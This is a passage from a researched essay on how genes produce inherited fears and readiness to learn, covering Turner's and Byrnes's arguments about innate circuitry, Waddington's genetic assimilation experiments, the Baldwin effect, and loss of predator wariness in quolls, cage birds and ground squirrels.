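The genome must therefore contain rules for building a brain, which are much shorter than a list of its connections. In 2024, Zador and colleagues simulated this by using a small artificial neural network as the "genome" that generated the connection strengths of a much larger one. They could compress the description by several orders of magnitude, and the larger network sometimes performed almost as well before training as a fully trained one. On the harder problems, these networks also learned related new tasks faster. So a short description can encode a lot of inborn ability, at least in simulated networks that are far simpler than brains.

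The rules might also concern learning itself. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* (Lotem and Halpern, 2025) proposes that genes control what an animal pays attention to, how much each encounter strengthens a memory, and how quickly the memory decays. Apart from a few basic innate associations, genes don't directly encode the structure of the animal's knowledge. In one example, each sighting of something adds one unit to its weight in memory, the weight falls by 0.1 units a minute, and the memory becomes permanent at four units. An animal that sees the thing every five minutes will remember it permanently after about half an hour, but one that sees it once an hour never will, because each trace disappears long before the next sighting.

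A small genetic change could prepare such an animal to learn. If a sighting added four units instead of one whenever it coincided with another animal's alarm, a single frightening episode would be enough. Alternatively, genes could make snake-like shapes more noticeable, so that more encounters add to the weight. The first change corresponds to a bias in learning and the second to a bias in perception, which psychologists have had trouble separating in babies. Lotem and Halpern say that any theory of this kind is unlikely to be quite right, and their weights don't correspond to anything measured in a neuron. But the theory shows that preparing an animal to learn can take far less information than giving it the finished knowledge.

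Evolution may not need to make innate predictions very accurate. *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* simulated foraging animals and found that when individuals could learn, their innate predictions about which cues meant good food could be relatively poor, because learning corrected them.

### Can genes refer to a concept that the brain has yet to learn?

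The genomic bottleneck still leaves room for a modest number of precisely specified circuits. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that a circuit that makes people afraid of death almost certainly could not be one of them, for a reason unrelated to storage space.

Turner's argument starts from a problem in AI. Suppose that a developer wants an AI to value trees and expects it to form a concept of a tree during training. Before training starts, the developer cannot write a program that will reliably find this concept in the finished network, because nobody knows where it will be or what form it will take. Turner thinks that genes are in the same position with respect to the brain:

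1. People are not born with concepts such as death or cheating. They learn them.
2. Where a learned concept ends up in the brain, and which pattern of activity represents it, depends on the learning, so neither is predictable in advance.
3. Genes can build a circuit that responds to something only if that thing will be in a predictable place.
4. Genes therefore cannot specify a circuit that becomes active whenever a person thinks about death, and only then, and that causes fear.
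5. Signals from the senses do arrive in predictable places. Genes could specify a crude detector for cute faces, for example, with connections from the retina, and make it trigger a feeling of reward.

Turner concludes that most human values and biases must come from fairly simple inborn circuitry combined with learning. On this view, genes can still influence whether people seek power or love their families, but only indirectly.

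The argument depends mostly on the second premise. If the concept of a person forms in roughly the same place in everyone, genes could specify a circuit that connects to that place. Turner replies that the brain's functional areas develop very differently in people who are blind from birth. A circuit wired to the usual location would miss the concept in their brains, yet blind people care about others as much as anyone does. This is a good argument against fixed locations, but it doesn't rule out other mechanisms. Turner at first put the chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events below 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, then lowered it to 3%.

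One objection from readers was that animals had circuits for regulating hunger and responding to danger long before they had a cortex. On this view, the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body, so its concepts are connected to the older circuits from the start. For example, if you imagine a menacing person with a weapon, your body prepares to fight or run. Turner agreed that the argument should have covered these circuits in more detail, but asked how anyone knows that they give genes access to abstract concepts. The weapon example doesn't settle this, since someone who had learned that weapons are dangerous would react the same way.

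Another reader suggested that genes could identify a concept by example. They might encode a few rough examples of trees, and a mechanism in the mature brain could then find the neurons that respond most strongly to all of them. Death could similarly be identified as whatever follows severe illness, resembles dreamless sleep and stops other creatures from doing things. The genes would then not need to specify where in the brain a concept is located. Turner accepts that this is possible but doubts that it would work in practice. Quintin Pope, who worked with Turner on these ideas, pointed out that children often have to be told that death is bad and isn't just a long sleep. If genes attached an aversion to the concept once it formed, children should acquire the aversion as soon as they understood what death was.

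The two sides disagree partly about what counts as "direct". Both accept that genes affect values and that only a few things are hardwired. A more useful suggestion from the discussion was to look for a gene whose only effect is to change how people think about, say, seeking power. Such a gene would show that genes can act on individual concepts, even if the mechanism is roundabout. Showing that a gene has no other effects would be hard, and nobody in the discussion offered an example.

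Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, has a more detailed proposal for how the indirect route could work. He divides the brain into a large part that starts out with no useful knowledge, which includes the cortex, and a small part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, that genes specify in detail. The small part has its own crude detectors, one of which might respond to small things that scuttle. When a spider runs across the floor, that detector causes a jolt of alarm. The jolt also trains a separate learning circuit, which receives input from much of the cortex and gradually comes to predict the jolt from that input. After a few spiders, the cortical activity that represents "spider" is a good predictor. From then on, the person may feel alarm on merely hearing that there is a spider in the next room, even though the detector has no movement to respond to.

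In this account, genes supply a detector, a response and a circuit that learns what tends to precede the response, so they never have to locate the concept of a spider. This interests Byrnes and Turner because a developer might be able to shape an AI's values in a similar way, without first finding its concepts. If the account is right about brains, animals should have fast, crude detectors outside the cortex that imitations can fool. What an animal ends up fearing or loving should also depend on what set off those detectors while it was learning.

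### Crude detectors in mice and chicks

Rodents seem to have a detector of this sort for birds of prey. Mice freeze or run for shelter when a dark disc expands on a screen overhead, as a diving hawk would appear to, even though the disc otherwise looks little like a hawk. They can respond within a quarter of a second. *The neural circuits of innate fear* suggests from this speed that the signal goes through little central processing and may reach the brainstem's defence circuits directly.

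Baier, Reinhard and colleagues (2025), in *The neural basis of species-specific defensive behaviour in Peromyscus mice*, investigated how evolution has adjusted this response. They compared two closely related species of deer mice. *Peromyscus maniculatus* lives in dense vegetation and *Peromyscus polionotus* in open fields, where a running mouse is presumably easier to see. All the mice were born in the laboratory, so different experiences with hawks cannot explain how they behaved. The researchers varied the contrast of the disc to make it more or less threatening:

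| Contrast of the disc | *P. maniculatus* that escaped | *P. polionotus* that escaped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32% | 10 of 27 | 12 of 41 |
| 72% | 24 of 25 | 6 of 28 |
| 100% | 25 of 27 | 22 of 32 |

Both species mostly froze when the threat was weak and ran when it was strong, but the open-field species, *P. polionotus*, needed a threat about twice as strong before it switched to running. Eyesight didn't explain the difference, because neurons in the superior colliculus, the midbrain area that receives the visual signal, were equally sensitive to contrast in both species. The species also responded differently to an unpleasant sound, which made 12 of 24 *P. maniculatus* run but only one of 19 *P. polionotus*.

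Baier and colleagues traced the difference to the dorsal periaqueductal grey, a region further along the pathway that helps start an escape. When they used light to activate neurons there, *P. maniculatus* sped up but *P. polionotus* did not. When they suppressed the same region in *P. maniculatus*, these mice hesitated as long as their open-field relatives before running. A third species, *P. leucopus*, also tends to run, so the change probably occurred in the open-field lineage.

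The study did not identify the genes responsible, and it concerns an inborn response, not a readiness to learn one. It does show how little evolution may need to change. The detector and the two possible responses stayed the same, but the threshold for switching from one response to the other shifted. Hopi Hoekstra, one of the lead researchers, says in VIB's *Scientists discover brain switch that controls freeze-or-flight survival instincts* that natural selection "often tweaks existing neural circuits" instead of building new ones. *Ambient Light Impacts Innate Behaviors of New-World and Old-World Mice* likewise found that deer mice and laboratory mice have a similar set of defences against threats from above.

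Newly hatched chicks show how a detector can guide learning. Versace and Vallortigara describe two preferences chicks have about movement, besides their preference for face-like patterns. When chicks see only points of light marking an animal's joints, they prefer points that move as they would on a walking animal to points that move as they would on a rotating rigid model. They also prefer an object that starts moving by itself to one that moves only after something else touches it. These preferences are harder to fit into Turner's account than a face detector is. Telling a self-propelled object from a pushed one requires keeping track of two objects and the order of events, so "simple" inborn circuitry has to detect more than a pattern on the retina. Still, the chick can rely entirely on what it sees, without first having a concept of an animal.

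John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed that chicks and human babies have two systems for faces. One contains general information about what a parent looks like, and the other learns to recognise particular individuals. In people, there is some evidence that areas beneath the cortex, such as the superior colliculus, cause a newborn's initial attraction to faces, and that the cortex matters more later. Byrnes proposes much the same division of labour, although researchers have not fully identified the circuits.

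The two systems work together in imprinting, in which a chick becomes attached to the first conspicuous object it encounters and follows it. That object is usually the mother hen, but birds have also imprinted on people and gliders. One of Turner's critics took imprinting as proof that genes can locate a learned concept, in this case "my mother", through a rough stand-in. Turner replied that the stand-in is something the chick can see, so the genes never had to locate a concept. I think both descriptions fit the facts, because the chick becomes attached to something it has learned to recognise, and the genes did not need to specify what that would be.

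### When the usual environment is missing

Nobuo Masataka reported in 1993 that laboratory-raised squirrel monkeys generally feared snakes if their diet had included live insects, while those that had eaten only fruit and manufactured food mostly did not. None of the monkeys had met a snake before, so the insect-eaters could not have learned the fear from snakes. Wild squirrel monkeys catch insects all the time, so anyone who studied only wild monkeys would probably conclude that the fear needs no experience.

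It isn't clear what the insects contributed. Perhaps a monkey has to handle small living things before it reacts to anything that moves like an animal, or perhaps catching prey sharpens its attention to certain shapes. Either way, a monkey's ordinary diet would provide this experience in every generation, so the genes did not have to encode its effects.

In cases like these, animals often inherit a simple cue and a rule for learning from it, and the environment determines what they learn. The genes need to encode little, but the result is only as dependable as the environment. A chick becomes attached to the hen it hatches beside, but the same chick may follow a person if it hatches beside one instead. Dunlap and Stephens's flies have the same weakness. After 40 generations in which only smell was worth learning about, they would probably do worse than their ancestors if colour predicted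 the quinine instead.

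## How does a response that once needed a trigger become inborn?

Rhesus monkeys fear snakes only after seeing another monkey's terror, while deer mice run from an expanding dark disc without having to learn to. In genetic assimilation, selection makes a trait that first needed an environmental trigger appear without it. The British biologist Conrad Waddington predicted this in 1942 and later produced it in fruit flies. He worked with a wing defect, not a behaviour, but the reasoning applies to any response that some individuals are genetically more prone to produce than others.

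### Waddington's crossveinless flies

A fruit fly's wing has a short vein, the posterior crossvein, that joins two of the long ones. Every fly in Waddington's wild Edinburgh strain had an intact crossvein under normal conditions, but a burst of heat at the right age could disrupt it. Waddington (1953), in *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character*, describes the following procedure:

1. Heat pupae to 40°C for four hours, starting 17 to 23 hours after they form. In the first batch, 747 of 2,213 flies (34%) emerged "crossveinless", with anything from a small gap in the vein to no vein at all.
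2. Start two lines. Breed one only from crossveinless flies and the other only from heated flies with normal wings.
3. Heat the pupae of both lines in every later generation, and select in the same way.
4. In the crossveinless line, also let some pupae develop without the heat, and check their wings.

The percentages of heated flies that were crossveinless soon diverged:

| Generation | Line bred from crossveinless flies | Line bred from normal flies |
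| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 23% | 16% |
| 4 | 36% | 18% |
| 5 | 62% | 34% |
| 10 | 71% | 24% |
| 14 | 79% | 8% |
| 16 | 85% | 7% |
| 20 | 98% | 23% |
| 23 | 97% | 14% |

Some of the rise in the defect was not due to evolution. From generation 5 onwards, Waddington heated only pupae aged 21 to 23 hours, the most sensitive age, and the defect immediately became more common in both lines. The gap between the lines is therefore better evidence of evolution than the rise in either. Waddington also could not explain why the defect became more common again in the normal line after generation 16.

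None of the unheated flies were crossveinless until generation 14, when a few appeared. By generation 16, crossveinless flies made up 1–2% of the unheated group. Waddington mated these flies with each other and selected among their descendants. Four of the resulting lines were 67% to 95% crossveinless at 25°C with no heat shock, and 99% or 100% at 18°C. Selection on the response to heat had thus produced the first few flies that were crossveinless without it, and direct selection on those flies made the trait common in their descendants.

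### Why this is not the inheritance of acquired characters

Waddington's title sounds like a defence of Lamarckism, the discredited idea that parents pass on changes they acquire during their lives. According to Nijhout (2025), in *Genetic assimilation, robustness and plasticity are key processes in the development*, Waddington meant to provoke but was not defending Lamarckism. On this account, the flies already differed genetically in how easily heat disrupted the vein. The heat made those differences visible, and Waddington bred from the flies at one end of the range.

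The normal-winged line shows that heat alone does not create the inherited defect, because those flies went through the same heat in every generation and their unheated offspring were never crossveinless. But it does not rule out Lamarckian inheritance, because the parents in that line had never acquired the defect and so had nothing to pass on. A 1959 experiment by Bateman provides evidence against Lamarckian inheritance. Bateman repeated the selection in a strain with almost no genetic variation. Some flies lost the vein when heated and were bred, but the defect became no more common and never appeared without heat. If flies could transmit the defect merely by having acquired it, this strain should have responded to selection too.

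Bateman's result also counts against the account in *Conrad Waddington and the origin of epigenetics*, in which the new trait first passes to offspring by "soft" inheritance and only later becomes genetically fixed. Selection among existing genetic differences explains both stages.

A population with uniformly normal wings contained a lot of hidden genetic variation affecting wing veins. Biologists call this cryptic genetic variation, and Nijhout describes one way it builds up. A protein called Hsp90 binds to certain misshapen proteins and blocks their activity, so mutations that would otherwise deform the animal accumulate without visible effect. In 1998, Rutherford and Lindquist found that flies with defective Hsp90 developed a wide range of deformities. They bred flies selectively for several of these deformities, and some flies continued to show them even with normal Hsp90.

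### The threshold account

The simplest explanation of assimilation treats the crossvein as a threshold trait. Many genes, along with chance, contribute to an underlying quantity called liability, which varies continuously from fly to fly. A fly is crossveinless if its liability exceeds a threshold; otherwise its wings look normal. *Evolution of genetic assimilation* illustrates this with an imaginary substance that causes the defect when its concentration exceeds a threshold. A heat shock lowers that threshold, and selection raises the average amount of the substance that flies produce.

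Suppose that liability follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Without heat the threshold is 3, and heat lowers it to 1. Selection then raises the mean to 2 and leaves the spread unchanged:

| | Without heat (threshold 3) | With heat (threshold 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before selection (mean 0) | 0.1% | 16% |
| After selection (mean 2) | 16% | 84% |

Before selection, only about one in a sample of 1,000 unheated flies would have the defect, too few for a breeder to found a line. If the flies were heated, about 160 would show it. Breeding from these raises the mean, and eventually a good part of the population exceeds even the higher threshold. After selection, an unheated fly is as likely to have the defect as a heated fly was at the start.

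Waddington's figures fit this pattern if heat had a stronger effect than in the example. In generation 16, about 85% of heated flies and 1–2% of unheated flies were crossveinless, which implies that heat lowered the threshold by slightly more than three standard deviations.

### Did development become better buffered?

Waddington thought that canalisation was also involved. In his view, natural selection had buffered normal development, so that a fly usually grows a crossvein despite small disturbances in its genes or surroundings. Selecting for the defect would at first make it more frequent, but it would also buffer the new course of development, until flies followed that course whether or not they had been heated. Waddington suggested that two sets of genes might be involved, one that stabilised the new course and another that replaced the heat as the switch into it. He looked for this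 division in his crosses but found little sign of it. He even remarked that the genes' effects might simply add up until they passed a threshold, though he still preferred canalisation.

If the mean liability is all that has moved, the evolved flies should be about as sensitive to disturbance as their ancestors. If Waddington was right, sensitivity should instead rise while a population is between the two stable outcomes and fall again once the new trait is established.

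Marzec and colleagues tested this in 2022. They started with wild flies caught in a Michigan orchard and bred six lines selected for the defect, three selected against it and three unselected controls, with 50 breeding pairs per line. They used a milder heat shock than Waddington's, 37.5°C, because his had killed many pupae. Crossveinless flies that had developed without heat shock appeared in generation 15, much as they had in Waddington's experiment, and all six lines selected for the defect eventually produced them.

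Marzec and colleagues tested for changes in buffering by feeding male flies a chemical that causes mutations, then checking more than 100,000 descendants for deformed eyes and wings. The lines partway through selection were no more sensitive to the new mutations than the others. They also raised flies at six temperatures between 16°C and 31°C and found little difference between the lines in how their wings responded. They concluded that assimilation had occurred without any detectable evolution of canalisation. Their test of sensitivity to small environmental disturbances was weaker. The selection also lasted only a couple of dozen generations, so buffering might still evolve around a trait that selection favours for much longer.

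The same experiment also addressed a dispute over where the variation came from. Genes to Genomes, a genetics blog, reports that Fanti, Piacentini and colleagues repeated Waddington's procedure with modern sequencing and found that new mutations can also drive assimilation. In Marzec's flies, assimilation relied on existing variation. When the researchers crossed flies from different assimilated lines, most of the offspring were still crossveinless. That would be unlikely if each line depended on its own new mutation, unless the mutations were dominant, and crosses with the control lines ruled out dominance. Many genes contributed, in combinations that only partly overlapped between lines. The researchers also looked for long stretches of the genome with unusually little variation, which a powerful new mutation leaves when it spreads quickly and carries neighbouring DNA with it. They found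 none. Assimilation therefore does not need new mutations, though they may well matter in other populations.

The dispute over canalisation bears on how durable an assimilated trait is. If assimilation always built new buffering, a trait that no longer needed its trigger would also be hard to disturb. Under the threshold account, a population can stop depending on the trigger and still be only slightly above the threshold. Nijhout cautions that an assimilated trait may be less robust than one that evolved naturally, because further genes have to evolve to stabilise it and remove harmful side effects. Marzec's selected lines had such a side effect, at least in uncrowded conditions, where fewer of their eggs survived to adulthood than in the lines selected for normal wings.

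### Selection can also strengthen the trigger

Waddington later showed that useful traits can evolve in the same way as the missing vein, which doesn't benefit the fly. He raised larvae in nearly lethal concentrations of salt and bred from the survivors, adding more salt each generation. After 21 generations, the flies tolerated up to twice the salt concentration of seawater and had much larger anal papillae, the organs that regulate their salt.

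Assimilation is only one possible outcome. In *Evolution of a Polyphenism by Genetic Accommodation*, Suzuki and Nijhout (2006) worked with a mutant strain of the tobacco hornworm, a normally green caterpillar. The mutants are black, but heat stress turns some of them greener. Selecting for a larger colour change produced a strain that depends on temperature more than its ancestors did, with black caterpillars in the cool and green ones in the heat. Another strain lost the response and stays black at any temperature. "Genetic accommodation" is the broader term for selection that strengthens or weakens a response to the environment.

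The switch between the colours involves juvenile hormone, which also helps control insect growth and moulting. *Molecular mechanisms underlying the evolution of a color polyphenism by genetic accommodation*, a 2025 study of the two strains, found that signalling by this hormone changes with temperature in the flexible strain but stays low at all temperatures in the black one. Suzuki and Nijhout (2008) crossed the strains in *Genetic basis of adaptive evolution of a polyphenism by genetic accommodation* and traced the difference to one gene with a large effect and many with small effects. Which individuals leave offspring determines whether a response comes to need its trigger more or less. The experimenters chose which hornworms bred, but in nature that would depend on whether the same colour was best in all weather.

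### The Baldwin effect

In Waddington's experiment, the heat-induced trait gave the flies no advantage, and they left offspring only because he picked them. Learning is different because what an animal learns may keep it alive. In 1896, the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that this could steer evolution. Suppose a venomous snake reaches an island of monkeys with no inborn fear of it. The monkeys that learn to avoid it survive. Among them, those that need less experience to learn do a little better, and over many generations the fear might become inborn. Until then, learning keeps the population alive. Like assimilation, the Baldwin effect is not Lamarckian, because no monkey inherits what its parents learned.

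*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) simulated this idea. Each organism has a brain with 20 possible connections and a gene for each one. The gene can be 1 (the connection is present), 0 (it is absent) or ? (learning decides). The brain is useful only if all 20 connections are present. Having 19 is no better than having none, so without learning, selection can't favor organisms that are close, and a random string of 1s and 0s is correct only about once in a million.

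An organism with question marks tries random settings for them, up to 1,000 times, and stops if it hits on the correct brain. A single 0 makes success impossible. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, give the fitness formula for an organism that succeeds on trial *g*:

fitness = 1 + 19 × (1 − *g*/1000)

An organism born with the correct brain has a fitness of 20, and one that never finds it has a fitness of 1. The population has 1,000 members, and each member's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness. Offspring inherit a mixture of their parents' genes, including the question marks, but not the settings their parents found.

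At the start, a quarter of the genes are 1, a quarter are 0 and half are question marks. Only about three of the first 1,000 organisms have no 0s and could succeed. Any that succeed leave many more offspring than the rest, so the 0s quickly disappear. With learning, the population found the solution after producing far fewer than a million organisms, but Hinton and Nowlan never saw it do so without learning.

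### Why some genes stay undecided

The question marks did not disappear along with the 0s. The formula shows why. An organism with *n* question marks has a one in 2ⁿ chance of success on each trial. If its other genes are all correct, its average fitness is roughly:

| Question marks | Average fitness |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 7.9 |
| 8 | 15.2 |
| 5 | 19.4 |
| 2 | 19.9 |
| 0 | 20 |

Going from ten question marks to eight nearly doubles an organism's expected number of offspring, but going from two to none adds only about 0.4%, because an organism with two question marks needs just four tries on average. Good learners end up behaving almost identically despite their genetic differences, so selection between them is very weak and chance largely decides what happens to the last few genes.

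Fontanari and Santos therefore argue that Hinton and Nowlan showed only that selection favours the ability to learn, an unsurprising result. Demonstrating the Baldwin effect also requires the question marks to disappear. They ran the simulation many more times, continuing each run until the outcome was settled. With learning, the fully inborn solution took over in about 17% of runs, after 2,026 generations on average. Without learning, they estimate it would do so in about one run in ten million.

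Learning made an inborn solution vastly more likely, but most populations still never reached one. In one run, every organism had a question mark at the same one of the 20 positions by generation 91. The simulation has no mutation, so no organism could regain a 1 there. In a real population, mutation could restore the 1, though selection would still favor that change only weakly.

Making learning easier can also make the inborn solution less likely to take over. It took over most often when organisms had roughly 250 tries rather than 1,000, because with more tries, each one lowers fitness less. But when Fontanari and Santos let the number of tries evolve, selection favoured organisms with more of them, which was best for each organism but made the population less likely to reach the inborn solution. Learning also made that outcome less likely if correct genes were already common and question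 marks rare, because evolution could then find the solution without learning.

Hinton and Nowlan deliberately chose an extreme problem, and they say that the Baldwin effect matters only where evolution would otherwise have trouble reaching a solution. A fear of snakes may not be such a case. Even a slight increase in caution is probably somewhat useful, so selection could increase it in small steps whether or not monkeys learn.

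### Testing it with flies

Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, tested whether learning speeds up or slows down the evolution of an inborn preference in fruit flies. They let the flies lay eggs on orange or pineapple jelly, and bred some lines only from eggs on the orange and others only from eggs on the pineapple. Half of the lines in each group could also learn which jelly to avoid, because it contained bitter quinine for the first three hours. The quinine was then removed, and the next generation came mainly from eggs that the flies laid three to six hours later. The flies initially laid 58% of their eggs on orange.

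After 23 generations, Mery and Kawecki measured the preferences of flies that had received no quinine lesson. Where selection favoured orange, the lines that could learn had evolved a weaker inborn preference for orange than the lines that could not, but where it favoured pineapple, they had evolved a stronger preference for pineapple. The pattern persisted at generation 46, when flies from each of the four surviving pineapple lines with learning laid 45–52% of their eggs on pineapple, compared with 41–43% in the pineapple lines without it.

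Mery and Kawecki suggest that whether learning weakens or strengthens selection on the inborn preference depends on which flies it helps most. Suppose that without learning, one fly would lay 40% of its eggs on pineapple and another would lay 50%. If learning adds 20 points to the first fly's share and 10 to the second's, both lay 60% there, and selection favors neither. The same happens to the good learners in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation. But if learning adds 5 points to the first and 15 to the second, the difference grows from 10 points to 20, and selection on the inborn preference becomes stronger.

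The experiment produced no data that could test this explanation directly. Among the pineapple lines, those that learned better tended to have a stronger inborn preference, as the explanation requires, but with eight lines at most, the correlation fell just short of significance. The explanation also has a gap, because by the time of the tests the pineapple lines showed no detectable response three to six hours after the lesson they had received in every generation. Perhaps they had responded earlier in the experiment, or perhaps only a few flies responded and those few mattered. Accidental insecticide poisoning also wiped out 14 of the 39 lines at generation 27. The experiment is good evidence that learning can push inborn preferences in either direction, but much weaker evidence about why.

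All the lines that had a chance to learn also became better learners by generation 46, even though their right choice never changed. Their inborn preferences were still far from perfect, so learning helped.

### When assimilation happens, and what it costs

Assimilation needs heritable differences in how readily individuals respond, as Bateman's genetically uniform flies show. The same response must also remain the right one for many generations, or selection will favour relying on experience instead. For a response to become fully inborn, individuals that respond without the trigger must do better than those that wait for it. Waddington created this advantage when he began breeding from flies that were crossveinless without being heated. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, the advantage comes from needing fewer learning trials, and it nearly vanishes once learning is quick.

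That may be why rhesus monkeys are born ready to learn a fear of snakes rather than already afraid of them. A young monkey can learn the fear by watching a frightened elder for a few minutes, so an inborn fear would help it little unless it was likely to meet a snake before then. Nobody has measured how often that happens, so this is a guess, but it suggests that very efficient learning can stop evolution from making a response inborn.

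An inborn response saves the time and risk of learning, but it is less flexible. The hornworms that stay black at any temperature can no longer match their colour to the weather. A monkey with a fully inborn fear of snakes might waste time fleeing from harmless ones, even after meeting many of them.

*Heliconius* butterflies and their relatives show how such a loss can become hard to reverse. Their caterpillars feed on passion flowers and defend themselves with poisons that release cyanide. Many species can take these poisons from the plant or, if the plant has none they can use, make their own. *Plasticity-first evolution via CYP405 loss shaped chemical defenses in butterflies* (Pinheiro de Castro, Cicconardi and colleagues, 2026) used chemical data from 743 butterflies to reconstruct how this ability evolved, and concluded that the common ancestor could do both. One group of species now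 gets almost all its poison from the plants. When the researchers disabled the CYP405A genes in a flexible species, its caterpillars made little or no poison. In the group that depends on plants, most copies of these genes lack parts that a working enzyme needs. If their plants stopped supplying usable poison, these butterflies would probably have to evolve the ability to make it again.

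## Why do some inherited fears outlast the danger while others vanish?

One might expect a fear to decay once the predator has gone, much as the butterflies' poison-making genes did once plants supplied the poison. Biologists call this situation relaxed selection, the weakening or end of the selection that used to maintain a trait. It has had very different effects on different animals:

| Animals | Time without the predator | Compared with | State of the defence |
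| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northern quolls on an island | 13 generations | Mainland quolls | Aversion to the smell of dingoes and cats gone |
| California ground squirrels at Lake Tahoe and Mount Shasta | 70,000 to 300,000 years | Squirrels from a place with many snakes | Behaviour towards snakes largely intact |
| Arctic ground squirrels | About 3 million years | California ground squirrels | No special response to snakes |
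| Cage birds born in captivity | One generation | Wild-caught birds of the same species | 10% react to a model hawk, against 90% |
| Woylies in a reserve without predatory mammals | Since 2010 | Woylies outside the fence | Less wary |
| Woylies in a reserve with one predatory mammal | Since 2016 (no foxes or cats) | Woylies outside the fence | About equally wary |

### Quolls, cage birds and the test of captive-born young

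The northern quoll is a meat-eating Australian marsupial about the size of a kitten. Quolls die when they try to eat cane toads, a poisonous invasive species, so in 2003 the Northern Territory government moved 45 of them to Astell Island, which had no toads, dingoes or cats. In 2016, biologists began returning quolls from the island to the mainland, but soon stopped because dingoes and feral cats were killing them.

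*The perils of paradise* (Jolly, 2018) compared island quolls with wild mainland quolls, and tested captive-born young of each group. According to Science News' *In a conservation catch-22, efforts to save quolls might endanger them*, the quolls got boxes of mealworms, and some boxes smelled of dingo or cat. The mainland quolls and their captive-born young avoided the boxes that smelled of predators, while the island quolls and their captive-born young ate the worms in them.

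Neither set of captive-born young had lived with predators, so a difference in experience cannot easily explain why only one set was afraid. Jolly and Phillips (2020), in *Rapid evolution in predator-free conservation havens*, therefore treat the loss of fear as evolved. Mothers could still have influenced their young other than through genes. Swapping newborns between mothers would test this, but that would be hard with an animal that carries its young in a pouch.

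The same comparison has the opposite result for cage birds. Carrete and Tella (2015), in *Rapid loss of antipredatory behaviour in captive-bred birds*, moved a stuffed buzzard towards caged parrots and songbirds at half a metre per second, and recorded whether each bird tried to escape, froze or called in alarm. Across 91 species, 94% of the birds from wild-caught species reacted, compared with 11% of those from species that people had long bred in captivity. Carrete and Tella found almost the same gap, 90% against 10%, in 16 species where they could compare wild-caught birds with the first generation born in captivity, so the difference need not have evolved over many generations in cages.

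None of the 16 wild-caught birds that Carrete and Tella tested with a brown water pump reacted to it, so they were not simply afraid of approaching objects. The captive-born birds had probably never learned what a hawk was, since one generation is too short for much evolution. Their lack of fear still had practical consequences. After accidental escapes, 30 of the 33 captive-bred birds returned on their own or were caught by people or a dog, compared with only two of the 23 wild-caught birds.

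If quolls lack a fear of dingoes only because they never learned it, training might restore it. Jolly, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *Training fails to elicit behavioral change in a marsupial*, tested this on captive-born quolls of island descent. Whenever a live dingo or dog was present, foraging quolls received a shock from the cage floor. After training, they avoided dingo scent no more than before. Perhaps they had lost not only the fear but also the readiness to learn it. But Jolly and colleagues accept that the training method may have been ineffective, and ethical limits prevented them from making it much harsher. The training also used a live animal, while the test used only its scent. To show that these quolls have lost the readiness to learn, researchers would need a training method that fails on them but works on quolls from another population.

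### Ground squirrels that still recognise snakes

California ground squirrels harass snakes by throwing sand at them and waving their tails. Rattlesnakes and gopher snakes, which eat squirrel pups, are absent from Lake Tahoe and Mount Shasta. By one estimate, the ancestors of the squirrels there had lived with little or no danger from snakes for 300,000 years. *Relaxed selection in the wild* (Lahti, Johnson and colleagues, 2009) gives only 70,000 years for the Tahoe squirrels, but even that is tens of thousands of generations.

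In one laboratory experiment, adult squirrels from both places met a caged rattlesnake or gopher snake in five-minute trials. They behaved much like squirrels from Folsom Lake, where both snakes are common. In another, pups born in the laboratory to Folsom Lake squirrels recognised a gopher snake at 40 or 41 days old, the first day they showed any sign of seeing patterns. They also responded to it like adults, which is dangerous for a pup small enough to be swallowed. One explanation is that the circuit for recognising snakes has to form early, when brain development varies little between animals. The circuit would then be canalised, meaning that it develops in much the same way in each animal.

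A critic of this research argued that the squirrels might have no inherited defence against snakes, and that any strange moving animal in a laboratory might make them anxious. Richard Coss, a psychologist who has studied these squirrels, replied that their behaviour is specialised for dealing with snakes, and that squirrels from other snake-free populations generally show it too.

Squirrels' inherited defence against snakes seems to be specific to snakes. In *Evolutionary Dissipation of an Antisnake System*, Goldthwaite, Coss and Owings (1990) gave squirrels that had never met a snake ten minutes with either a gopher snake or a domestic rat. Above ground, California squirrels waved their tails only at the snake. In an artificial burrow, they harassed the snake more than twice as much as the rat. These squirrels came from a place with many snakes, however, so the experiment does not show that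 the defence stays specific where snakes are gone. An observation cited by Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey (2022), in *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours*, is better evidence on that point: squirrels in snake-free populations are wary of sticks that look a little like snakes. Sticks are familiar to squirrels, so this wariness is probably not a fear of new things.

Goldthwaite and colleagues also tested laboratory-born Arctic ground squirrels, a related species whose ancestors had been free of snakes for about three million years. The Arctic squirrels made many of the same movements as the California squirrels, but did not treat the snake differently from the rat. They also came closer to the snake, and it struck them more often. Fear of snakes is therefore hard to explain as only a reaction to novelty, because it was missing in the species for which snakes are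 most novel.

### Selection and transmission

A population can become less wary because wary animals leave fewer offspring, or because offspring turn out less wary than their parents. The Price equation separates these two changes. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it from a standard model of biological evolution. In slightly simpler notation, it is

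Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*/*w̄*, *z*) + E*w*(*z*′ − *z*)

Here *z* is an individual's trait, such as how wary it is, and *z̄* is the population's average. An individual's fitness, *w*, is how many offspring it leaves, and *w̄* is the average fitness. The first term, the selection term, is the covariance between relative fitness and the trait. It is negative if warier animals leave fewer offspring, and zero if wariness makes no difference to their number. In the second term, the transmission term, *z*′ is the average trait of an individual's offspring. The term averages the difference between offspring and parent over all parents, weighting each parent by its number of offspring.

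The change in the cage birds comes almost entirely from the transmission term. If 90% of the wild-caught parents feared hawks and all of them bred equally well, the selection term is zero. Only 10% of the young feared hawks, so the transmission term is minus 80 percentage points. For mainland quolls, the transmission term seems to be close to zero, since their captive-born young avoided predator scents as the parents did. The island quolls therefore probably lost this avoidance gradually through selection, over 13 generations.

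The equation is an identity, so it holds whatever caused the change. Its selection term, like any count of offspring, does not separate harm from wariness from bad luck, and its transmission term combines the effects of harmful mutations and missing lessons. Choosing between these explanations requires a model of how large each effect could have been.

### How costly was wariness?

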